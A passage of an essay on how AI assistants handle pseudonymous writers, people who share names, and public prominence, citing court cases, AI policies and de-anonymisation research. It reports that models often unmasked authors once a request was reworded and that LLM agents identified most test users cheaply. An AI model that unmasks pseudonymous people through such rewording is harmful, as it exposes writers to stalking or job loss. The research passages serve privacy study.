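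The High Court expected that a successful claim against Google would carry over to other search engines. That is less likely with AI assistants, because each developer trains its own models, possibly on different copies of the same information. Someone who wants assistants to stop mentioning an old conviction may have to persuade several companies separately, and each may weigh the public interest differently.

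All such procedures depend on the person making a request. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this for newspapers, which have to review an archived article only when someone asks, because having to check every old story would discourage them from keeping archives. But G. could find the article by searching for his own name, while the shoplifter may never learn that an assistant told her landlord about the shoplifting, and so may not know to make a request.

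## People known online by a pseudonym

It is hard to remove the link between a name and an old story, so some people write under a pseudonym to stop the link from forming. Suppose a midwife writes a blog called Ward Nine about understaffing at her hospital. It has 200,000 readers a month, and a health minister has replied to it. She is a public figure as Ward Nine, because she has sought an audience and influences a public debate, but she is a private individual under her legal name, and her neighbours don't know that she writes.

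An assistant can discuss the pseudonymous blogger Ward Nine as it would any other commentator, including whether her staffing figures are right, but the link between her blog and her legal name needs protection. Revealing that link, called de-anonymisation, lets her readers learn where she works and lets anyone who looks up her name learn what she thinks of her employer.

### A detective's blog

A detective constable in Lancashire wrote NightJack, a prize-winning blog about police work that also criticised government ministers. When *The Times* discovered who he was, he asked the High Court in London to stop the newspaper from naming him. Mr Justice Eady refused in *The Author of A Blog v Times Newspapers Ltd* (2009).

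In such claims, English courts first ask whether the person could reasonably expect privacy for the information and, if so, whether a public interest outweighs it. The detective failed at the first stage because Eady considered blogging "essentially a public rather than a private activity". Earlier claimants had won cases about matters such as health, sex and money, but the detective wanted to hide who was addressing the public. Eady accepted that bloggers may disguise themselves, but not that the law should stop people who work out their identities from revealing them.

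The judge would have ruled for the newspaper at the second stage too. Police regulations restricted what officers could disclose, and he thought the public could legitimately learn who was criticising the police and whether an officer was often breaking the rules. Readers could also weigh the blog's opinions better if they knew how senior its author was, or whether he had a personal motive.

The reasoning at the first stage is weak, because the detective had published his opinions but not his name. The media lawyer Steven Price pointed out in *Blogger busted* (2009) that it also applies well beyond the police. The legal blog Head of Legal said the ruling might be correct but called for a change in the law, so that anyone exposing a blogger who informs the public would have to show that doing so was in the public interest.

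Townend's *United Kingdom* (2009) reports that *The Times* then named him as Richard Horton and that his force gave him a written warning. The reporter had learned Horton's name by hacking his email. Press Gazette explains that he then worked backwards from the name until he found a way to reach it through public sources. Eady had proceeded on the basis that the reporter identified Horton by detective work, mainly from information online. The newspaper settled Horton's claim in 2012 for £42,500 plus costs, according to Press Gazette's *Times pays out £42,500 for Nightjack deception* (2012). Legal Futures' *LCJ uses Nightjack case to warn lawyers who mislead court* describes a later ruling that the newspaper's lawyer had recklessly allowed the court to be misled.

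Public clues can look obvious to someone who already has the name. An assistant asked whether a particular midwife writes Ward Nine may find a matching town, shift pattern and holiday, and overlook the fifty other midwives who match equally well.

### Slate Star Codex

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist, wrote the blog Slate Star Codex under his real first and middle names. A *New York Times* reporter discovered his surname and told him in 2020 that he would print it. Alexander expected the article to be mostly positive. According to Wikipedia's article *Slate Star Codex*, he said the reporter told him that using real names was newspaper policy.

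In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander says he objected because patients who could read his daily thoughts might form too personal a relationship with their psychiatrist, and because he feared that someone might stalk or attack him. In June 2020 he deleted the blog in protest. About 513,000 people read the post he put in its place, and supporters organised a petition.

Reason's *The New York Times's Inconsistent Standards Drove Slate Star Codex To Self-Cancel* accused the newspaper of applying its naming standard unevenly. Jackson (2020), in *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, saw no obvious justification for naming Alexander but warned against judging before all the facts were known. Alexander left his job, took steps to protect himself and began blogging again under his real name. The Times published its article soon afterwards,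 in February 2021.

There was less reason to name Alexander than Horton, since nobody had accused him of breaking his profession's rules by blogging. Readers might have wanted to know whether a man who wrote about psychiatry was really a psychiatrist, but a reporter could have checked that and told them without printing his surname.

### Four ways a name can be known

An open secret is a name that many people know but that neither the writer nor an established outlet has publicly linked to the pseudonym. Half the staff at the midwife's hospital may know that she writes Ward Nine. Alexander's surname was nearly an open secret before 2020. He had published some of the blog's content academically under his real name, and he admitted in his June 2020 post that he hadn't always kept the secret well. Oliver Sipple's case showed that a fact many people already know can still do great damage when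 it spreads further. If a user asks who writes Ward Nine, an assistant can say that the author uses a pseudonym and has not made her name public.

When a newspaper has published a pseudonymous writer's name once against their wishes, an assistant should consider whether the name helps to answer a public question. If a local gossip column named the midwife who writes as Ward Nine, an assistant that repeated her name would spread it to more people than the column did. Telling the user which newspaper named her would reveal almost as much, so the assistant should leave out both the name and the report. If the column had shown that Ward Nine was the hospital's finance director, the name would affect how readers should judge her complaints about money, and the assistant could give it and say who reported it.

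A name that the writer later confirmed is the easiest case. Alexander's confirmation is poor evidence that he wanted the attention, because he gave it under pressure, but he now writes under that name, so withholding it would protect nothing. His confirmation doesn't justify revealing his home address or any other pseudonym he may have used to discuss something more personal. Horton's name is now in much the same position because he brought a public claim for damages over the hacking.

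When no one has published the person's real name and an assistant could only infer it from clues, the assistant should not offer a name or a shortlist. It should also respond to every guess in the same way, as it should with questions about an actor's sexuality. Otherwise a user could identify the midwife by guessing each name on the hospital's staff list.

In all four cases, it matters whether the user starts from the pseudonym or the legal name. Someone who asks who writes Ward Nine already knows about the blog, but a landlord who types the midwife's legal name probably doesn't. Even if a newspaper has named her, the assistant has no reason to mention the blog to the landlord.

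### Whether to name the writer

The main argument for naming Horton was accountability. New Law Journal's *Bloggers exposed* notes that readers could trace some of his anecdotes to real cases, including rapes, although the judgment records a claim that he had taken particular care to disguise them. A victim who recognised herself would have had good reason to want him stopped. But his superiors were the people who could stop him, and they already had his name from *The Times*. His barrister argued that nobody else needed it. Eady replied that the public is entitled to know how police officers behave. That is true, but the press could have told the public most of that by reporting that a Lancashire detective had written about real victims, without naming him.

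Readers have a stronger claim to know about the person behind a pseudonym when that person has a conflict of interest. If a pseudonymous account praises a new drug and its owner works for the manufacturer, readers need to know about the job, which they can usually learn without the owner's name. The name is also relevant when the interest itself identifies the person, as it would for the drug's inventor.

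Fraud is the most convincing reason to name the person behind a pseudonym. Suppose an anonymous promoter raises $3 million for a cryptocurrency and disappears. The investors can't sue a pseudonym, and the police may not have much time to investigate. Courts can sometimes order a platform to hand over an account holder's details, but this is slow and expensive. An assistant's guess would be quicker, but it would be poor evidence in court, and a wrong guess might send angry investors to a stranger's house. Once prosecutors have charged someone, or an established outlet has published its evidence, the assistant can report the name.

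The first argument against naming pseudonymous writers is that it could endanger them. An assistant can't tell whether a blogger has a violent former husband, and if it wrongly assumes she is safe and names her, she can't become anonymous again. Not every writer faces this risk. The judge in Horton's case noted that nobody had suggested he was in physical danger, and many writers use their own names without being attacked.

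People can also lose their jobs after being named. Horton's lawyers said that publicity could lead to more serious disciplinary charges and make it harder for him to do surveillance work. Eady called the wish to avoid discipline an "unattractive" reason for an injunction, because courts should not help police officers hide possible misconduct from their superiors. That reasoning applies to an officer who breaks a rule, but not to someone like Alexander, who left a job although nobody had shown that he had done anything wrong in it.

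The free speech argument for protecting pseudonyms is that insiders will say less if they expect exposure. Newspapers have free speech too, and Eady gave theirs more weight. An assistant can respect both interests, because declining to name the midwife doesn't stop a newspaper from doing so. Head of Legal's proposal for the law would therefore suit an assistant. It would keep the pseudonym by default and require anyone who wanted an exception to show that the name is needed to answer a public question, and that knowing the writer's job, employer or financial interests wouldn't be enough.

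### Anthropic's rule about purpose

Anthropic's 2026 policy instead prohibits users from identifying, unmasking or locating people based on anonymous or pseudonymous activity "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". The prohibition depends on the user's purpose, so the same identification can be acceptable from one user and a violation from another.

The exemption for content moderation allows a forum moderator to check whether a new account belongs to someone she banned. The exemption for journalism allows a reporter to investigate who runs an account that spreads false claims about a vaccine. Neither exemption applies if the work serves a prohibited purpose. Read literally, the clause would also allow a curious fan to find out who writes Ward Nine. Anthropic's separate ban on collecting private information without permission might cover the fan's search, but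 its examples don't include the name behind a pseudonym.

The clause plainly forbids a man from using Claude to find his former wife's new account so that he can threaten her. It also forbids him from finding it just to keep watching what she posts, because the clause lists "surveil" as well as harm. The case of an employer who wants to know which employee complained online is harder to classify. He may say he is protecting confidential information, but if he intends to fire the employee, she would reasonably call that harm.

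Foreseeable harm raises a similar difficulty. *The Times* presumably wanted a good story and didn't aim to get Horton into trouble with his force, but that trouble was easy to predict. If "in order to" refers only to the user's aim, a reporter with the same aim would comply with the clause. If it also covers harm the user expects and accepts, the exemption for journalism becomes very narrow, because most reports that expose someone hurt them.

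A single message often doesn't reveal the user's purpose. "Do these two accounts belong to the same person?" could come from a moderator, a stalker or a novelist worried about her own second account, and the stalker can claim to be the moderator. The wording of a request is also a poor guide. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026), a study of identifying authors by their writing style, reports that models usually refused only open requests to unmask an author and often went ahead when the wording changed slightly. This is an observation from building a system, not a measured result, but it suggests that the models were responding more to vocabulary than to purpose.

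Anthropic can learn more from a user's history. Someone who asks who is behind forty pseudonymous accounts belonging to women in one town would stand out, but a man who asks about one woman would not, and he needs only one correct answer. For some work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, Anthropic lets users apply for verification and adjusted safeguards. A similar scheme for reporters and moderators would let Claude refuse these requests from unverified users and still help verified ones.

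### OpenAI's rule about information

OpenAI's privacy rule is based mainly on the kind of information, so the result depends on whether the link between a pseudonym and a name counts as private. A name on its own usually isn't private, since people routinely give theirs to strangers. The midwife has told strangers her name and about Ward Nine, but she has kept the connection to herself. The connection is therefore the part that deserves protection, although OpenAI doesn't say so.

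If the link between a pseudonym and a real name is private, the model should withhold it from everyone, including reporters, because OpenAI allows no exception for a good cause. If the link isn't private, the model should usually assume that the user means well and answer. It should refuse if the user reveals an illicit aim, but it isn't allowed to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to help. A reporter and a stalker would therefore probably get the same answer if neither explained why they were asking.

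When an ordinary, unverified user asks, the safer choice is to treat the link as private. This frustrates some honest people, but they can often do what they need without a name. The moderator, for instance, can ban the new account for breaking the forum's rules. Uploading the posts shouldn't change the result, because OpenAI's exception for transforming a user's own material doesn't let the model infer missing parts, and a pseudonymous author's name is a missing part.

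### How well models link accounts to people

Researchers studying de-anonymisation need to know people's real identities to check their results, but they must avoid exposing people who are hiding. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, mostly avoided this problem by studying people who had already publicly connected their accounts to their real identities. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person based on their posts.

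The agent named the right person in 226 cases, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person in 25 and mostly gave no name in the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers estimate that the agent did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours.

They also tested the reverse, starting with 987 known people and looking for their accounts among about 89,000. At 99 percent precision, meaning that 99 percent of the answers it gave were correct, the best method had a recall of 45 percent, meaning that it found 45 percent of the people who could be found. An older technique, adapted from research that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named film reviewers, had a recall of 0.1 percent.

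People who write more are much easier to identify. In a test that split Reddit users' activity between different film forums, the system identified 3 percent of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more, at 90 percent precision.

In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Researchers who didn't already know the scientists' identities then tried to identify them. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the scientist. Lermen and colleagues believe they identified nine of 33, but they had to judge the matches themselves and couldn't fully confirm them.

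The main results probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying very hard to hide, and may have written more freely than the midwife would. On the other hand, the researchers used models such as GPT-5.2, which newer models have since surpassed. Giving the model more time to reason also raised recall at 99 percent precision from 36 to 45 percent.

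A larger share of the answers are also wrong when few of the account holders are among the candidates, just as a fairly accurate test for a rare disease would mostly flag healthy people. A system can avoid most such mistakes by answering only when it is very confident, and Lermen and colleagues estimate that theirs would still find some people even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. But a user who demands a best guess is asking the assistant to answer even when it isn't confident.

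### Obscurity as protection

Most pseudonymous writers have relied on practical obscurity, meaning that someone could identify them but almost nobody would take the trouble. In 2009, a newspaper reporter broke into an email account to expose Horton. If a similar search now costs a few dollars, Eady's view that people may publish whatever they can deduce leaves bloggers with much less protection than when he wrote it.

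An assistant therefore shouldn't treat the link between a pseudonym and a real name as public just because the assistant could work it out. It can check whether the writer or an established outlet has already published the link. If the assistant can find the name only by combining the midwife's posts with a staff list and a race result, it would be disclosing the midwife's identity itself.

Refusals by assistants can't fully replace the protection that obscurity used to provide. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can block determined attackers, because identifying someone behind a pseudonym breaks down into the ordinary tasks of summarising, searching and ranking. They suggest that platforms also limit automated collection of users' posts. Refusals are still worth having, because many of the people a blogger fears are not determined attackers. An angry colleague who asks once and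 gets no name may well give up.

Some people are still hard to identify. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, which offers some reassurance for NT1 and NT2. A blogger who has published for ten years is more exposed, because each post about a shift, a commute or a school play reduces the number of people she could be. She can write more carefully from now on, but other people may already have copied her old posts.

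## Private people who share a name with someone else

When several people share a name, an assistant may attribute one person's record to another. It first has to work out which person a question or source refers to, a step called identity resolution, because it can't judge how well known someone is until it knows whom the user means. The steps below follow from this task and are not a developer's rule.

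Suppose a famous footballer and a dentist in Leeds share the name Oliver Tranter, and a user asks about "Oliver Tranter, my dentist in Leeds". An assistant would need to do four things:

1. List the people the name could refer to. A search will return mostly the footballer, so the list also needs a place for people with no web page at all.
2. Look for clues in the question and the rest of the conversation, such as a job, a town, a date or the word "my".
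3. Choose a person if the clues are strong enough, and otherwise ask the user which one they mean.
4. Check each retrieved source against the chosen person, and discard any source that shares only the name.

If the assistant chooses the wrong man at the third step, it may tell the user about the footballer's drink-driving conviction. The user will probably notice, because the answer will also mention goals and transfer fees. But if the user asked only whether the dentist has a criminal record, a one-word "yes" gives no sign of the mistake.

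Errors at the fourth step are harder to spot. The assistant may correctly choose the dentist, find his surgery's website, and then add a conviction from a court report about a builder in Bradford who is also called Oliver Tranter. Since the qualifications and address are right, the user has good reason to believe the conviction is the dentist's too.

### What a clue is worth

Bayes' rule shows how a clue changes the odds that a user means one person rather than another. It multiplies the odds before the clue by how much more likely the clue is if the user means the first person than if they mean the second. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of people who type only "Oliver Tranter" mean the footballer and 5 percent mean a private person. The odds are 19 to 1 that a user means the footballer, so answering about him is a sensible default.

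Now a user adds "my dentist in Leeds". People who mean the footballer would hardly ever write this, so suppose the probability is 0.001. For people who mean a private Oliver Tranter, suppose it is 0.2. The new odds are:

19 × (0.001 ÷ 0.2) = 0.095 to 1

The probability that the user means the footballer is therefore 0.095 ÷ 1.095, or about 9 percent. Among 20,000 users, for example, 19 of the 19,000 who mean the footballer use the phrase, as do 200 of the 1,000 who mean a private person. An assistant that always chose the most famous person with that name would be wrong for 200 of those 219 users.

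The other 91 percent is only the chance that the user means a private Oliver Tranter. A particular court report may still be about someone other than the dentist. If the assistant finds a report of an assault by an Oliver Tranter from Leeds and is 90 percent sure it describes the dentist, the chance that both matches are right is about 82 percent, assuming the errors are independent. Nearly one answer in five would then connect the conviction with the wrong person.

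Those odds are good enough for giving the surgery's opening hours, since a mistake would mean a wasted trip for the patient, but much too low for saying that the dentist has an assault conviction. A mistake about the conviction could lose the dentist patients, and the patient might have gained little even from a correct answer. The assistant can also only roughly estimate the odds, because it rarely knows how many people in Leeds share the name.

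### Battle v. Microsoft

In July 2023 Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft over an AI-written summary in its search engine, Bing. According to Mondaq's account of his complaint, he is a US Air Force veteran and adjunct professor who runs an aerospace education business. A man with a slightly different name, Jeffrey Leon Battle, had tried to join the Taliban shortly after the 11 September 2001 attacks and went to prison for it.

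Bing's summary described the two men in one paragraph. The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements* explains that the summary moved from the professor's career to the other man's crime with the words "However, Battle was sentenced". Haynes Boone gives the sentence as 18 years, for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. As the law firm Quinn Emanuel points out, an AI system can combine individually accurate facts into a false and harmful statement. In this case, the false statement was that the facts all described one man.

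Section 230, a US statute, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that it would protect Microsoft, because Bing itself connected the two people, which no other known site had done. By the same reasoning, a blogger who quotes one page about a professor and another about a criminal is generally protected, but probably not if he adds words that make the two look like the same person.

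Battle, who represented himself and sought $25 million, would still have had to prove at least negligence. His best evidence might have been his claim that he told Microsoft about the error and the company didn't promptly fix it. The court never ruled on negligence. On 23 October 2024 it sent the dispute to arbitration and put the case on hold, according to the law firm BCLP.

Citing a source didn't prevent the error. Battle complained that the summary linked to the Wikipedia page for Jeffrey Leon Battle. The link could have alerted a careful reader, but it probably made the claim look better supported to everyone else. Bing could have avoided the mistake by checking whether anything besides a similar name connected the convicted man with the professor.

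### Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert

AI systems can also attribute someone else's criminal record to a public figure. Ashley MacIsaac is a Cape Breton fiddler who has won three Juno awards, Canada's main music prizes. He was due to play at Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia in December 2025. Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reports his claim that the concert was cancelled after community members saw a false summary in Google's AI Overview, which appears with its search results. According to the summary, a court had sentenced him for sexual assault and internet luring, and he was on a sex offender registry.

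Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for at least $1.5 million. According to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*, he claimed Google was liable for "foreseeable republication", which roughly means that Google could have predicted people would repeat the claims. He also argued that Google should not owe less just because software made the statements instead of a human spokesperson, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*.

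On 29 July 2026, Ashley MacIsaac filed a notice ending his defamation lawsuit against Google, Ridder reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*. Neither side immediately commented, so it isn't clear whether they settled. The word "mixup" in the headline suggests that Google's system confused him with another man, which is plausible, but the case ended without a ruling on the cause.

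MacIsaac's fame should have made the error easier to catch. If a court had convicted a well-known musician of sexual assault, Canadian newspapers would have covered it heavily, so the lack of coverage was strong evidence against the claim. For an unknown dentist, a lack of coverage would mean very little, because most minor cases get none. An assistant therefore has fewer ways to catch a false match when the person is private.

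The concert also shows how quickly people act on such a summary. An organiser who thinks there is even a small chance that a performer has abused children may cancel to be safe.

### Martin Bernklau's court reports

Martin Bernklau covered trials in the German city of Tübingen for decades. When he asked Microsoft's Copilot who he was, it described him as a 54-year-old man who had confessed in a child abuse case. heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* says Copilot also gave his full address, his telephone number and, on request, a route to his home.

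Martin Bernklau's name was on reports about abuse, violence and fraud because he wrote them, and Copilot apparently mistook him for the defendants. No one else with his name was involved. The sources and the town both matched the right man, so checking identity alone would not have caught the error. An assistant also has to establish what part a person plays in a source. A court report may name a judge, two lawyers, a victim, a witness and a journalist along with the accused, and all of them could appear near the word "abuse".

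With the address and phone number, anyone who believed the accusation could also find him.

Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no real person counted as the author of the statements. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Bernklau's attempt at legal action initially failed. A data protection official in Bavaria then contacted Microsoft. The entries disappeared for the time being, according to a broadcast report transcribed on alugha.

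### An invented crime in Trondheim

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb reproduces the answer in its *Complaint* (2025), which it filed for him with Norway's data protection authority. ChatGPT generated an account in which his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. In this account, he had murdered them, had tried to kill his third son and was serving 21 years in prison.

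None of this had happened, though Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the complaint calls the age gap between the boys in the story "eerily similar" to the real one. The story doesn't seem to have come from a namesake's crime. According to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, noyb searched newspaper archives and other sources and found no real case behind it.

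Identity resolution couldn't have helped, because there was no second person and no source to match. The correct details also made the story more dangerous, because a neighbour who checked it against what he knew would have found the right town and the right number of boys. Matching details are useful only when they come from an independent source, and an assistant shouldn't mention a crime if it has no source for it.

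noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) says that ChatGPT stopped repeating the story once it began searching the web for people it was asked about. Search is a good remedy for invention, but it also supplies the pages that a system can confuse, as Bing did with the two Battles. A developer that adds search therefore has to check matches more carefully.

The complaint relies on the accuracy principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. noyb wants OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggests a fine. It also argues that a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't remove this duty. Ireland's regulator has since taken the lead on the case, which noyb lists as pending.

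Canadian regulators have criticised OpenAI over accuracy. MLT Aikins' *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI’s ChatGPT* reports that they found several failings in how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*, OpenAI must better explain how users can challenge what ChatGPT tells them. This helps only people who look themselves up, as Holmen did.

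### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not say the name "David Mayer". 404 Media found that typing it anywhere in a prompt produced an error and ended the chat, and that asking ChatGPT to read the name backwards didn't bypass the block. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

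Some of the reasons for the blocks are fairly clear. Hood, an Australian mayor, took legal action after ChatGPT falsely claimed that police had arrested him for bribery. According to Willison (2024, *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*), he settled with OpenAI out of court. In a comment on Techdirt's article, the journalist Benj Edwards dated the filter to April 2023, after the dispute with Hood. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, and a newspaper article to support it. But according to TechSpot, Turley told reporters that he never threatened to sue and that OpenAI never contacted him. Zittrain, another law professor, said he hadn't asked for a block and didn't know why there was one.

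Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer the filter was meant for. One David Mayer was a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the name as an alias, and the professor's family said this had disrupted his travel, bank transactions and academic letters. OpenAI would not say whether there was a connection. It told reporters that a tool had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*.

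The watch list and the filter are both flawed because they match names rather than people. A teacher called David Mayer could not have asked ChatGPT to improve his CV if his name was on it. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* describes a user who ran into the block after changing their name in ChatGPT's settings to David Mayer. Blocking "Brian Hood" to remedy one false claim also blocks all the true ones, so residents cannot ask about their mayor's actual decisions.

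The block also affected only the consumer versions of ChatGPT, so companies using OpenAI's models through its programming interface could presumably still get false claims about Hood. noyb objects that blocking hides false data without correcting it. During an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could block data on certain prompts but couldn't correct it.

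A block can still be reasonable as an emergency measure. If ChatGPT is generating the false claim that a man murdered his children, stopping it immediately matters more than finding an elegant solution. But the filter should target the false claim about that particular man, and the developer should remove it once there is a better fix. OpenAI removed the block on "David Mayer" within days of the publicity, which suggests the block was unnecessary.

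### Remedies for mistaken identity

Entrepreneur reports that after the fix, ChatGPT answered a question about David Mayer by saying that the name could refer to several people and asking for more detail. This is usually the best response when the clues are weak, because it takes the user a few seconds and reveals nothing about anyone. The assistant should ask for a broad clue, such as a profession, because asking for an age or address would encourage the user to share more of a private person's information.

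A clarifying question doesn't help if the system confuses the two people after asking it. Bing could have asked whether the user meant the professor and still added the other man's conviction to the answer. Google's AI Overview appears without a conversation, so it has no natural chance to ask. Such a system can show separate results for separate people, as search engines did for years, or leave out the summary.

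When all the candidates are public figures, listing them is quicker than asking the user which one they mean. An assistant can say that Oliver Tranter may be a footballer or a Victorian architect and let the user choose. Listing private people would intrude on their privacy by giving a stranger the jobs and towns of everyone with the name. The assistant should therefore name only the public candidates and add that the user may mean someone else. Even then, it should not offer a landlord asking about a tenant a choice between a professor and a convicted terrorist, since the landlord might take the tenant for the terrorist.

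Stating uncertainty works for harmless facts but protects people much less from accusations. If the assistant isn't sure which Oliver Tranter ran a marathon in 2019, it can say so, and a wrong guess will do little harm. But "This may be a different person, but an Oliver Tranter was convicted of assault" still gives the patient of a dentist with that name a reason to switch. Holmen feared the same reaction from some people, who think there is no smoke without fire.

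For accusations and other damaging facts, the assistant should require two specific, independent identifiers to match, besides the name, before it connects a source to a person. "Dentist" and "works at a dental surgery" count as one identifier, and living in Leeds is a weak one because hundreds of thousands of people do. A father and son may share a name, an address and a family firm, so the assistant should also look for details that conflict. If the convicted man was 61 and the dentist qualified four years ago at 25, the assistant should not connect them, however many other details match.

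This rule will sometimes make an assistant withhold a true and important fact, because many court reports give only a name, an age and a town. That is a loss to a patient whose dentist has in fact hurt someone, but a limited one, since the patient can often check a source that identifies people properly. Britain's register of dentists, for example, gives each one a registration number, which distinguishes the dentist from the footballer and the builder in Bradford who share his name. An assistant that can't tell whether the assault report is about the dentist can leave it out and tell the patient how to look him up on the register.

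## How an assistant can judge how well known a person is

Once an assistant has worked out which Oliver Tranter a user means, it still has to judge how public he is. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents discussed above don't explain how a model should do this, so this section relies on its own argument. An assistant can use prominence signals, meaning any evidence of how public a person is, such as a job title, a Wikipedia article or a follower count.

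Most of these signals measure fame, which is different from having a public role. A judge in a small town can send people to prison even if few residents could name her. Millions of people may search for a woman who survived a kidnapping, but she has no power over them. An assistant that relied only on fame would discuss the survivor's life freely and refuse to discuss the judge's rulings.

### Offices, coverage and followers

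A stated office is the best evidence of a public role because it shows what power someone holds, and an assistant can usually check it on a government or court website. Job titles are less reliable, since a bank may call hundreds of its staff vice-presidents while a powerful political donor may have no title. People also leave office, so the assistant needs to know when someone served.

News coverage shows that editors thought a story was worth printing. Coverage is better evidence when several newsrooms did their own reporting, since forty websites can carry the same agency story. The subject of the articles matters more than their number. Ten reports on how a judge ran a trial are evidence of her public role, but ten thousand reports on a kidnapping show only that the crime was newsworthy. A lack of coverage is weak evidence that someone has no public role, especially in a town without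 a newspaper.

Search volume measures curiosity about a person, whether or not there is a good reason for it. A sudden rise often means someone has just gone viral or been accused of something by strangers, which is when misidentifications are most likely. An assistant should treat a spike in searches for an unfamiliar name as a reason to be more careful.

Follower counts are poor evidence of a public role, as the furniture restorer and the water board member showed, and people can also buy followers.

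The user's own description of a person is the easiest signal to fake. A man looking for his former wife can call her a famous influencer. An assistant can accept a description that calls for more caution, such as "my neighbour", but should check one that would let it discuss more facts about the person. Some descriptions are easy to check. If a user mentions "the councillor who voted against my extension", the council's minutes should show who that was.

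### Familiar names inside a model

A model's own familiarity with a name is also a signal of how well known a person is, and researchers can partly observe it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) to break a model's internal activity into many features. Each feature tends to become active for one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a tone.

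Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each of the models' internal features, they calculated the difference between how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones. They picked the features that best separated the two groups across all four categories. The feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", neither of which exists.

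The researchers then asked a Gemma 2 chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

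At Anthropic, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. It seems to work as follows:

1. When a user asks the assistant something, features linked to being unable to answer become active by default.
2. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.
3. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them, and the model answers.

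When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined because it couldn't find a sports figure with that name. It answered basketball when they asked about Michael Jordan. When they strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

This mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a person's name but lacks the information to answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave a famous one that he didn't write. The features for familiar names were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the tendency to decline. When the researchers inhibited those features enough, the model declined. It had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study.

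This kind of error may be especially likely for semi-public people. A model might recognize a restaurant owner with a few reviews and answer a question about his past, but get the answer wrong because it has too little information about him.

Lindsey and colleagues were fairly cautious about their results. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They also had to push features well beyond their usual levels to change the model's behaviour much. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features didn't make it decline to answer the question about Jordan.

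### What later research found

Artificially strengthening a feature can change behaviour in ways that its normal activity doesn't. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the features Ferrando and colleagues had found in the smaller Gemma 2 model. Strengthening the unknown-name feature with the original method raised the share of questions the model declined from 33 to 79 percent. But setting it to a high value within its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

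Che and Li also compared questions that used a common name with questions that used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the video game Battlefield Play4Free. Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the model's entire internal state at that point from the common-name question into the alias question recovered nearly all of the gain, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none. The model's internal activity therefore contains useful information about familiarity, but a developer couldn't measure familiarity reliably from this one feature.

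Reading more of a model's internal activity works better, though the result depends on the language the model learned from. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested 12 models on 1,440 Polish names of athletes, writers, musicians and cities. He invented 240 of them; the rest ranged from obscure to famous, as measured by visits to their Polish Wikipedia pages. A simple classifier read each model's internal activity before the model began to answer.

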